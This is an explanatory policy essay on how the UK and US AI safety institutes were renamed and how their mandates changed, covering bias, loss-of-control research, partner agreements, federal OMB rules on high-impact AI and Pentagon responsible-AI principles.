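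Kyle told Onwurah that the new name was closer to what the public expected of such a body, though he cited no survey. In Munich he also gave a commercial reason for the change, saying that businesses will only use AI if they can trust it. European officials had used the same argument in 2019 to justify the word "trustworthy".

Leaving loss of control out of the press release matters because many people judged the change by that text. Fortune (2025) asked Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, why it no longer focused on societal risks or on AI getting out of control. The question was fair about societal risks but mistaken about control, since Kyle said in Munich that the institute's scientists were studying how AI could undermine human control. He also said that losing control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, had to be avoided "at all costs".

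### The mandate, topic by topic

The institute set out its new priorities in more detail in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK (2025) summarised on 6 May 2025. Here are the topics beside those in the founding paper of 2023:

| Topic | Founding paper, 2023 | Renaming, February 2025 | Research agenda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | "Dual-use science", with details withheld |
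| Cyber attack | Included | Included | "Cyber misuse" |
| Other crime | No separate topic | Added, with fraud and child sexual abuse as examples | "Criminal misuse" |
| Loss of control | One of four testing priorities | Included, except in the press release | "Autonomous systems", "control" and "alignment" |
| Societal impacts | One of four testing priorities | Not listed | "Human influence" and "societal resilience" |
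| Bias | Included under societal impacts | Excluded | Not listed |
| Freedom of speech | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not listed |

The institute's founding mandate did not include freedom of speech. The closest items were disinformation campaigns and manipulation, which the UK government had planned in 2023 to study. When ministers ruled out work on free speech and bias, only the exclusion of bias removed something from the written mandate. The founding paper had promised tests for "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination", and suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias.

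The other societal impacts were missing from the list in February, but several were back by May. Under "human influence", the AI Security Institute planned to study persuasion, deception and the one-sided emotional bonds that people form with chatbots. Under "societal resilience", it would track problems such as overreliance on AI, disruption to jobs, and markets made unstable by interacting AI agents. The institute called this second area "a new research activity for 2025", although societal impacts had been one of its priorities from the start.

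The institute kept the societal harms that could affect a whole country, such as mass manipulation or a failure of infrastructure, and left out unfair treatment of particular people or groups. A recruitment program that marks down women fell under the 2023 definition of AI safety but has no obvious place in the new agenda. Privacy, another founding topic, has no heading of its own.

### Can both claims be true?

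The press release's claim that the institute's work "won't change" seems to contradict its claim that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* presented the two claims together the same day.

They are compatible if the institute had never done much on bias. Hogarth said in the press release that its focus had been on security "from the start", and Kyle told Parliament much the same. A critic of the rebrand also treated the narrow focus as existing policy. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, complained that the government was "doubling down on the Institute's focus on narrow AI risk". Bhatti wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good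 practice in using AI, and so had no reason to help the government look consistent.

The official papers suggest otherwise. The founding texts explicitly covered bias, and when the AI Safety Institute later described its approach to evaluations, it referred to a government paper that included societal impacts among three main areas of risk.

The claims therefore conflict if they describe the institute's mandate, but may not if they describe the scientists' daily work. The second reading is also awkward for the government, because it implies that the institute had neglected part of its founding mandate. Even leaving bias aside, "won't change" was an overstatement, since the same press release announced a new team. Kyle probably meant that the existing scientists would continue their existing projects.

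In Munich, Kyle also defended the exclusion on principle, saying that the institute's staff "are not politicians" and so should not decide what counts as bias. This is a good reason for scientists not to invent their own definition of discrimination, but a weaker reason for them not to measure it, because Parliament has already defined unlawful discrimination in the Equality Act. A tester could check a model against that law without making a political choice. Kyle's argument works better for kinds of bias that have no such agreed definition, such as a chatbot's political slant.

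### The criminal misuse team and the security partners

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The UK government said one area of focus would be AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, it had announced plans to ban owning AI tools optimised for producing such images.

By May the team had started work on crime more broadly. The AI Security Institute had worked with government partners to write requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from an employer without the auditors noticing, to see which models would answer. It still described child abuse images as an "emerging area" that it was exploring. In July, UKTN (2025) reported that the institute was hiring for three strands of this work, which were risk modelling, technical research and interventions. It had not yet decided what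 the interventions would be.

The partnerships are harder to judge. The press release presented three of them as part of the change:

- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, would help assess whether frontier models could assist with dangerous science.
- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, would contribute its expertise.
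- The Laboratory for AI Security Research would work alongside the institute.

Yet in his letter ten days later, Kyle wrote that the institute's scientists already "collaborate closely" with the defence laboratory. The government had also promised in the institute's founding paper to draw on defence and national security experts. These links existed before the renaming, which made them more prominent and perhaps closer.

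Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In the same speech he mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had just surprised the industry with a strong model. Open models were already in scope in 2023, but the attitude to publication sounds different. The founding paper said that the institute would "make its work available to the world", though it allowed for exceptions. In Munich, Kyle said of the new tests that "we can't discuss these results publicly" and that Britain would share them with allies. In this respect the institute was starting to behave like a security body, though it has continued to publish a good deal of research.

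### What the critics objected to

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London that studies AI's effects on people and society, objected to the removal of bias from the institute's remit. In the AI Safety Institute's founding paper, the government had named it as one of the organisations whose work on societal impacts the institute would build on. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias. He said this could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", and that it was unclear whether anybody else in government had a plan to deal with them.

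Birtwistle also pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. If he was right, the exclusion would undermine the government's own aim, since ministers had justified the security focus partly as a way to build public confidence. In remarks carried by UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, he linked the new name to Britain's refusal that week to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, and described the government as "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'".

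Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, told The Independent that the move was "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried that if the government ignored the data used to train models, the biggest internet platforms would make decisions about it alone.

AI Now, an American research institute critical of the AI industry, had a nearly opposite complaint. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, worried that the AI Security Institute would do security badly; she did not mention bias. Companies were starting to offer frontier models to armed forces and intelligence agencies, and those models have weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, for example to extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might investigate this, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would give such systems "a clean chit" too early.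 She wanted independent evaluation of the kind used for safety-critical equipment, "insulated from industry partnerships".

The institute doesn't certify any system as safe, which partly answers Khlaaf's concern. But ministers and generals could still take a favourable test result as approval, and the institute isn't insulated from industry. In the press release on the new name, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore using the company's AI in public services. A different government unit made that agreement, but announcing the two together did nothing to ease the concern.

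### What became of the programmes on bias

In reply to the first group of critics, Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias through other work. He gave two examples, the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems do what their makers claim.

The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a small grant scheme near its end. According to the UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the department launched it in 2023 with the funding agency Innovate UK, and two regulators supported it, the data protection authority and the equality commission. The scheme provided a little over £465,000 in total, less than 1% of what the institute receives in a year. A contract notice from DSIT (2025), Kyle's department, records £37,040 for King's College London's work on the challenge. That contract ended on 31 March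 2025, five weeks after the letter. The government published the findings in December and described the scheme in the past tense.

Even a larger, permanent version of the challenge wouldn't have replaced the work the institute had given up. The challenge funded new ways to find and reduce bias in AI systems, whereas the founding paper had promised that government scientists would examine the most advanced models for bias themselves.

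AI assurance has lasted longer, although the government came to present it mainly as a business opportunity. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* included plans to "corner a new AI trust industry". Private assurance firms can test for bias, which may help with a bank's loan software or an employer's recruitment program, but only if the bank or employer wants the test. Birtwistle's doubt about whether the government had a plan looks justified on this evidence. Kyle's reply was accurate when he gave it, but one of his two examples was about to end.

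### The mandate in late 2026

The institute's page on the government website now gives its mission as "to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That wording is broad enough to include bias. The exclusion of bias comes from Kyle's statement in February 2025, so a later minister could reverse it without changing the mission. The same page places the institute in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government, although the institute's own website still names the science ministry.

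Loss of control has stayed in the mandate. The 2025 agenda had separate programmes on control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it has the wrong goals, and on alignment, which means getting it to behave as people intend. The AI Security Institute said the alignment team would begin with the honesty of systems as they develop "past AGI to superintelligence". That is close to the problem MIRI raised with the White House in 2016. The founding paper of the AI *Safety* Institute had not used the word "alignment". In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, along with human influence and societal resilience, but bias remained off the list. Its publications that spring included a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

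Ministers have meanwhile brought loss of control into security policy. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026), the government said it would consider covering AI that evades human oversight in the rules around its cyber security bill. The institute and the NCSC were also working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents.

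The change of name did not give the institute legal power to make companies hand over their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it still has none. They consider the institute highly effective, but warn that its access depends on the companies' goodwill and has been under threat.

The word "safety" has also returned to ministers' speeches. On the day of the October announcement, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called the safety of the British public "a non-negotiable priority" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He also spoke of protecting people from "new social harms", and gave the ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent as an example. He presented this as work for ministers and legislation, and the institute's role as understanding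 advanced systems and helping to shape technical standards.

At the end of November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to The Straits Times in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence showed the techniques would be adequate for much stronger systems.

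Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and used it to argue for an international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), called this a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham also offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want their models independently evaluated. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

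## What changed when the US institute dropped "safety"?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the US institute's name on 3 June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and gave it a new list of tasks. Officials had started removing the word from the institute's paperwork three months earlier. Because the American changes came at different times, it is easier to tell which were connected to the name than in Britain, where the name and remit changed together.

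### The partner agreement of March 2025

The institute shared some of its work with a consortium of outside organisations. When NIST first called for members in 2023, it invited organisations "interested in AI safety" to help "enable safe and trustworthy AI". Each member signs a research agreement with NIST, which covers the skills NIST expects it to bring.

In March 2025 NIST issued a new version of the agreement. WIRED reported the changes in *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, available from EMEA Tribune. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the expected skills, and now asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It had also dropped work on tracing where content comes from and labelling synthetic content. Earlier agreements had encouraged researchers to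 find and fix bias related to gender, race, age or wealth, according to the trade magazine B&T.

The institute was still called the AI Safety Institute at this point, so the new name can't have caused the change. In *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, Whitford (2025) traced the change to Trump's directive against "ideological bias", which was starting to reach government scientists and their partners.

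The word "bias" remained, but its meaning changed. In the founding mandate it meant discrimination, whereas "ideological bias" in the new agreement suggests a chatbot's political slant. NIST no longer asked members to study discrimination, though the agreement didn't forbid them to do so on their own.

### Lutnick's six tasks

Lutnick announced the new name in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The word "safety" appears there only in the institute's old name. He set out six tasks, most of which are easier to judge beside the institute's earlier work:

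| Subject | Before June 2025 | Lutnick's statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Part of NIST | Part of NIST | Kept |
| Companies' models | Voluntary testing agreements | Voluntary testing agreements | Kept |
| Guidelines | On AI safety and trust in general | On the security of AI systems, plus help with voluntary standards | Kept, but narrower |
| Extreme risks | "Dangerous capabilities" | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Kept, with examples |
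| Discrimination and privacy | Included | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| AI-generated content | Included | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Adversaries' AI | No separate task | Tests for back doors and "malign foreign influence", and studies of how widely people use foreign systems | Added |
| Foreign governments | Cooperation with allies | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | Added |

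The testing agreements are the clearest case of continuity. The institute signed them with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to get access to new models before and after release. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) quotes the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, saying that safety "is essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation". So the institute was already arguing for innovation under its old name, although Kelly presented safety as a means to it.

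On AI-generated content, the list confirmed the change NIST had made to the partner agreement in March. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that Kelly had made watermarking, which helps people tell synthetic content from real content, a focus of the institute's work. It also contrasts the institute's earlier talks with allied nations with its new job of opposing foreign rules. That job is odd for a testing body because it requires taking a side in disputes over regulation. Lutnick also wanted the institute to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

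Lutnick did not define "demonstrable risks". His three examples are all dangers that testers can study by measuring how much a model helps an attacker. He may have meant the phrase to exclude more speculative dangers, especially loss of human control, which the British government kept in its institute's mandate. But he introduced the examples with "such as", which leaves the list open, and the institute has since gone beyond them. In November 2026 NIST announced that it had published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems.

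The most combative part of Lutnick's statement is the hardest to connect with the institute's work. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute never had the power to limit anybody, and Trump had already ended the reporting requirement in Biden's order.

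A week later NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, presented the change to the agency's advisory committee. The slide in Burkhardt (2025), *NIST Announcements*, covers the institute's role as industry's main contact in government and its place within NIST, but leaves out censorship, adversaries and foreign regulation. A single slide can't include everything, but these omissions made the change look like an ordinary reorganisation.

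### Continuity or a change of priorities?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that lobbies on AI policy, welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson pointed to the work on security vulnerabilities, model evaluations and the risks of domestic and foreign models. He thought the real challenge was for lawmakers to give the institute enough resources and authority.

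Paulo Carvao, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a bigger change. The day after the renaming, Carvao (2025) wrote that the emphasis had moved "from safety to secure innovation". He also noticed a contradiction in Lutnick's statement, which promised both to hold AI to national security standards and to free innovators from them. A month later, Carvao (2025) called the renaming "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities", from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to a vision that put innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all".

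Carson and Carvao were looking at different parts of the mandate. Carson is right about the tests for dangerous capabilities and the agreements that make them possible. But treating those as the whole "core mission" leaves out discrimination, privacy and synthetic content, all of which the Commerce Department named when it founded the institute. ARI also had a reason to stress continuity, because it wanted a Republican government to keep funding the institute. In its announcement, ARI traced NIST's work on frontier AI back to Trump's first term, although the work Trump gave NIST in 2019 was on AI standards, long before anyone had proposed an institute to test frontier models.

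Carvao's account fits the whole list better, though "above all" is too strong for an institute that still had to test for biological and chemical risks. He also called the renaming a "mark" of the new priorities, which doesn't necessarily mean it caused them. The dates fit this reading, since NIST rewrote the partner agreement in March, before the renaming.

### The instruction to revise NIST's framework

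America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, gave the institute a leading role in testing frontier systems for national security risks, alongside the companies that make them. It also assigned the institute to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. This applied the concern with ideological bias to foreign models and extended the work on adversaries' systems that Lutnick had announced in June.

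Another instruction required NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its voluntary 2023 risk framework, which lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. On the same day, Trump signed an order against "ideological agendas" in AI that the government buys. WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reports that the order counted diversity, equity and inclusion as a form of partisan bias. Trump said the government would buy only AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". "Fairness" was therefore still an official aim four months after NIST had removed "AI fairness" from its partner agreement, but Trump used the word to mean political neutrality.

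By early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the instruction, NIST had not published a revised framework. NIST repeats the instruction in a notice above the online text of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) and adds that a revised version "is in progress". In mid-2026, the framework's main page also mentioned the revision while offering version 1.0 for download. The latest items on NIST's AI news list on 5 December did not include a new version.

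NIST has not yet revised the framework, so its summary still warns that AI without proper controls can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes", and that AI can harm the environment. NIST has not explained the delay. The framework took several drafts and rounds of public comment to write, so a revision could be slow even if nobody at NIST objects to it.

It is also unclear how much the revision will remove. The instruction covers three topics, which do not include fairness or harmful bias. If NIST follows it literally, all seven characteristics could remain, including "fair, with harmful bias managed". But if officials treat any concern with unequal outcomes as a reference to equity, they will have to rewrite much more.

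The administration was removing particular subjects from NIST's guidance, but apparently not the word "trustworthy". The instruction did not mention it, and NIST has kept using it. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a new supplement to the framework, on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure".

### The consortium loses "safety" too

The institute's consortium of partners kept "safety" in its name for almost a year longer than the institute did. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as part of the continuing shift in approach under Trump. In its notice, NIST cited Trump's January 2025 order and the Action Plan as grounds for the consortium's new work.

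NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* say that "much of the Consortium's previous work will continue". NIST wants more emphasis on measurement, standards, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption". Members may publicly describe their role only with a statement written by NIST, which says the consortium promotes the "innovative and secure development and use of AI". "Innovative and secure" replaces "safe and trustworthy". NIST's press office must also clear any opinion piece that members plan to publish about the consortium.

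The six working groups have changed less than the public wording. NIST restarted the old group on chemical and biological security. Another group, with "Bias Effects" in its title, will look for solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models. It is working with IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, and aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. NIST has to remove the subject of misinformation from its framework, but it still seems to be an acceptable research topic when misinformation threatens the quality of intelligence.

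### Two directors and an unfinished law

The institute lost two directors in 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that one lost the job in April within days of being hired. His successor, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department and the research organisation MITRE, resigned in July after three months.

According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but still hadn't done so in November. These problems had little to do with the institute's name, which didn't change between June 2025 and Fall's departure.

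The institute has no statute of its own, so Lutnick could announce a new name and a new list of tasks in a press statement. Congress could make the institute more stable by writing it into law, and on 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to do so. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, replacing "Standards" with "Security" and keeping the same initials.

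The bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum that Congress had provided for 2026. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the institute would need. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the institute could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to settle the amount later. Both parties were therefore willing to support the institute three years after Biden's government founded it, which is some evidence for Carson's reading. The full House and the Senate would still have to pass the bill.

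### Closer to the White House

While the bill waited, the administration was moving control of the institute towards the White House. In April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information, says that three senior institute officials were to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

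The Associated Press then reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked officials at the institute to report informally to one of its offices. The AP relied on two anonymous former government officials, and the White House didn't answer its specific questions. The two reports differ on how many people are involved and how formal the arrangement is, but they agree on its direction and seem to rely on different sources.

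Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others argue that being closer to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

The institute was never legally independent of the president, because the commerce secretary works for him. But it had some distance from politics at NIST, which, as Whitford notes, has long guarded its apolitical reputation. The critics' fear is hard to test from outside, since the institute had already stopped publishing its reports on how models performed. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*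 reported in September that the text was still unreleased. The institute has a role in that framework, so outsiders can't read all the rules it works under.

### A third name and the same six tasks

The second renaming was part of a government-wide change in which Trump ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the change as an attempt by the president and technology executives to improve AI's image. By 30 September 2026 NIST's main page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*, and by 12 October the institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

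Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. The government now uses it for AI in general, and Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. Nothing in the institute's tasks indicates that its job is now to prepare for machines much cleverer than people, although its new name might suggest this.

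The institute's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the six tasks from Lutnick's June 2025 statement almost word for word. "SI" has replaced "AI" throughout, so the institute now evaluates "adversary SI systems". The only other change to the list is that it now refers to NIST staff in general rather than to the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. It still includes "demonstrable risks", with the same three examples, and the duty to resist foreign regulation.

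NIST's technical reports now use the new vocabulary too. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft guide to attacks on machine learning, which covers "Agentic SI Systems", meaning AI agents. Researchers generally call these systems AI, though NIST says the guide's terms are consistent with the research literature. That may be true of the names for the attacks. Two weeks later the institute asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability people gain from using AI, for example to make a weapon. Measuring that kind of help was part of the work on dangerous capabilities before either renaming.

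This second renaming is the best available test of the effect of a name alone, because the president, the commerce secretary and the parent agency all stayed the same. The tasks stayed the same too. In March 2025, by contrast, NIST changed what it wanted from its partners while the institute still had "safety" in its name. Trump's order and the Action Plan explain the changes to the partner agreement, the consortium and the framework better than either new name does. The move towards the White House also began under the second name, about six months before the third was in use.

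The effect of the June 2025 name change is harder to judge because Lutnick announced the new name and the tasks in one statement. He could have given the same six tasks to a body called the AI Safety Institute. Still, keeping "safety" in the name while dropping it from the mandate would have been awkward, and a new name may have made it easier for a Republican administration to keep an institute that the Biden administration had founded.

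## When does a new word change a legal rule?

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the terms "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI with "high-impact AI" in the rules for federal agencies, and the agencies' duties changed. In September 2026 it replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in almost all new federal documents, but the only change in anyone's duties was that officials had to use the new term. The Pentagon kept the phrase "responsible AI" but changed what it required.

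### From "rights-impacting" to "high-impact"

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. In March 2024, under Biden, it issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's budget director replaced it on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Congress had required guidance of this kind in the AI in Government Act of 2020, which probably helps explain why the administration replaced Biden's memo instead of just cancelling it.

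| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Terms that trigger duties | "Safety-impacting AI" and "rights-impacting AI" | "High-impact AI" |
| Effects on people's rights | Civil rights, privacy, equal opportunity, and access to government services | Civil rights, privacy, access to things such as housing, credit and jobs, and access to government services |
| Effects on safety | Life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, strategic assets | Health and safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets |
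| When OMB presumes that a listed use counts | The AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | The AI is "a principal basis" for the decision |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024, with a possible one-year extension | 3 April 2026 |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if they are small, short and approved by the agency's chief AI officer |
| Waivers | The chief AI officer can grant them | The chief AI officer can grant them |

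The two definitions are similar, although the second leaves out the environment. Merging the two terms into one mattered more. In 2024, every system in either category needed a basic set of safeguards, and "rights-impacting" systems needed further ones. According to the National Law Review, the extra safeguards dealt with equity, fairness and algorithmic discrimination. Once there was only one category, OMB had to apply each extra safeguard to every system in it or drop it.

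The change extended some protections and removed others. The right to a human review and a chance to appeal, which had applied only to rights-impacting AI, now applies to all high-impact AI "when appropriate". So does a duty to take feedback from the public. On paper, people harmed by a safety system therefore gained some protection. But OMB dropped the duties to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and to offer a human alternative to those who wanted to opt out.

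Waivers changed much less than some summaries suggest. The law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists waivers for high-impact AI among the "key differences" in the new policy, but chief AI officers could already waive the safeguards in 2024 on practically the same two grounds: that a safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or that it would unacceptably impede critical operations. Under M-25-21, the officer must still make a written case for each system, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

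The new exemption for pilots is easier to use than a waiver. The officer only has to certify that the pilot may go ahead, and the agency then applies the safeguards "where practicable". OMB requires pilots to be limited in "scale and duration" but gives no maximum for either, so agencies could set very different limits.

According to the law firm Mintz (2024), agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the safeguards, obtain an extension or waiver, or stop using the system. Four months later, OMB rescinded the rules and gave agencies 365 days to document that they had put the new ones in place, so an agency that had missed the first deadline effectively got another year.

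Other changes of wording had little or no direct effect. In 2024 OMB listed risks to the "efficacy, safety, equitableness, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, or lawfulness" of a decision. Its 2025 list omitted only "equitableness". It kept "fairness", which also appears in Trump's order on AI that the government buys. The omission reflects the same political aim as the instruction to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework, but no safeguard depended on that word alone.

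M-25-21 also tells agencies to use AI that is "trustworthy" and to innovate "responsibly". Its definitions section explains terms as ordinary as "customer experience", but not these two. An official who wants to know what the memorandum requires for a particular system has to look up the definition of "high-impact AI".

### A fraud detector under both sets of rules

Suppose an agency that pays unemployment benefit uses a program to score claims for signs of fraud, and payment stops when the score is high. Fraud detection is a good test case because mistakes can do serious harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and its risk-scoring system took nationality into account.

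Under the 2024 rules, the program was presumed to be rights-impacting because OMB's list of such uses included detecting fraud against government services. According to Crowell's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, before using such a system an agency had to write an impact assessment covering its purpose, expected benefit, risks and data, and then test how well it worked in real conditions. If the benefits didn't outweigh the risks even after the agency had tried to reduce those risks, the agency should not use the program.

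The extra safeguards then required the agency to check whether the program performed worse for some demographic groups, consult the people it would affect, and provide a human review for claimants who thought the program was wrong. Where practicable, the agency also had to tell claimants when AI had led to a decision against them. It didn't have to let them opt out, because OMB made an exception for systems used only to detect fraud. That exception is sensible, because people committing fraud would be the most likely to opt out.

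The 2025 rules also list fraud detection, so the same program is presumed to be high-impact. The agency must still test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and ensure that a person can intervene. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the program must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. In some ways, these rules assign responsibility more precisely than the earlier ones did.

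The largest differences are in what the claimants can find out and what the agency has to measure:

- **Notice.** The agency no longer has to tell claimants that AI was involved. They can still ask for a human review, but someone who doesn't know that a program flagged the claim may not know what to challenge. Benefits law may entitle them to a letter saying that the payment has stopped, without entitling them to that explanation.
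- **Discrimination.** The agency must describe any data it has on legally protected groups and plan for harms "such as unlawful discrimination". It has no explicit duty to compare the program's errors across those groups, although it might have to do so to find out whether it is breaking the law.
- **Benefits against risks.** The agency must stop using the program if "proper risk mitigation is not possible", but the explicit requirement for benefits to outweigh risks has gone.

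A small change to the program might also take it outside the rules. Suppose it only chose which claims an investigator would examine, and stopped no payments itself. In 2024 OMB's presumption covered AI that "significantly influenced" the outcome, as this program would. The 2025 presumption covers only AI that is a principal basis for the decision, and according to a footnote, AI can be part of a process without meeting that condition. The agency could argue that the investigator's findings were the real basis. It could have argued this in 2024 too, because the underlying definition of rights-impacting AI also used the phrase "principal basis", but the presumption would have been against the agency.

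In March 2025, a month before the replacement appeared, a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union urged OMB to keep the notice requirement. ACLU (2025) argued that public lists of AI uses and notice to "negatively affected individuals" both protected civil liberties. OMB dropped the notice requirement but kept the lists. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually, so a researcher or journalist may learn that the fraud detector exists even if the claimants don't.

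The Federation of American Scientists describes the newer memorandum as similar to the old one in many respects, but with a "more flexible, agency-driven model". That summary is fair, and it means a claimant's protection now depends more on which agency pays the benefit. Claimants can't enforce either memorandum by itself in court, because OMB wrote in both that it was not creating rights for the public.

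### "Responsible AI" at the Pentagon

Neither OMB memorandum covers AI in national security systems. In a 2025 memorandum, the Trump administration's OMB referred officials to other policies for these systems, including the Defense Department's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. The reference is a little surprising because the administration had removed "responsible AI" from NIST's partner agreement the month before.

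The Pentagon's use of the phrase goes back to Trump's first term. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be:

- **responsible**: people exercise judgement and care, and remain answerable for what the system does
- **equitable**: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias
- **traceable**: staff understand the technology, and others can audit how it was built
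- **reliable**: the system has a well-defined use and the department tests it for that use
- **governable**: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off

"Responsible" was only one of the five principles, but by 2022, when the department published its strategy, "Responsible AI" had become the name for all of them. The principles still gave officials few specific tasks. The firmer duties for weapons were in Directive 3000.09 on autonomy, which the department revised in January 2023. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them.

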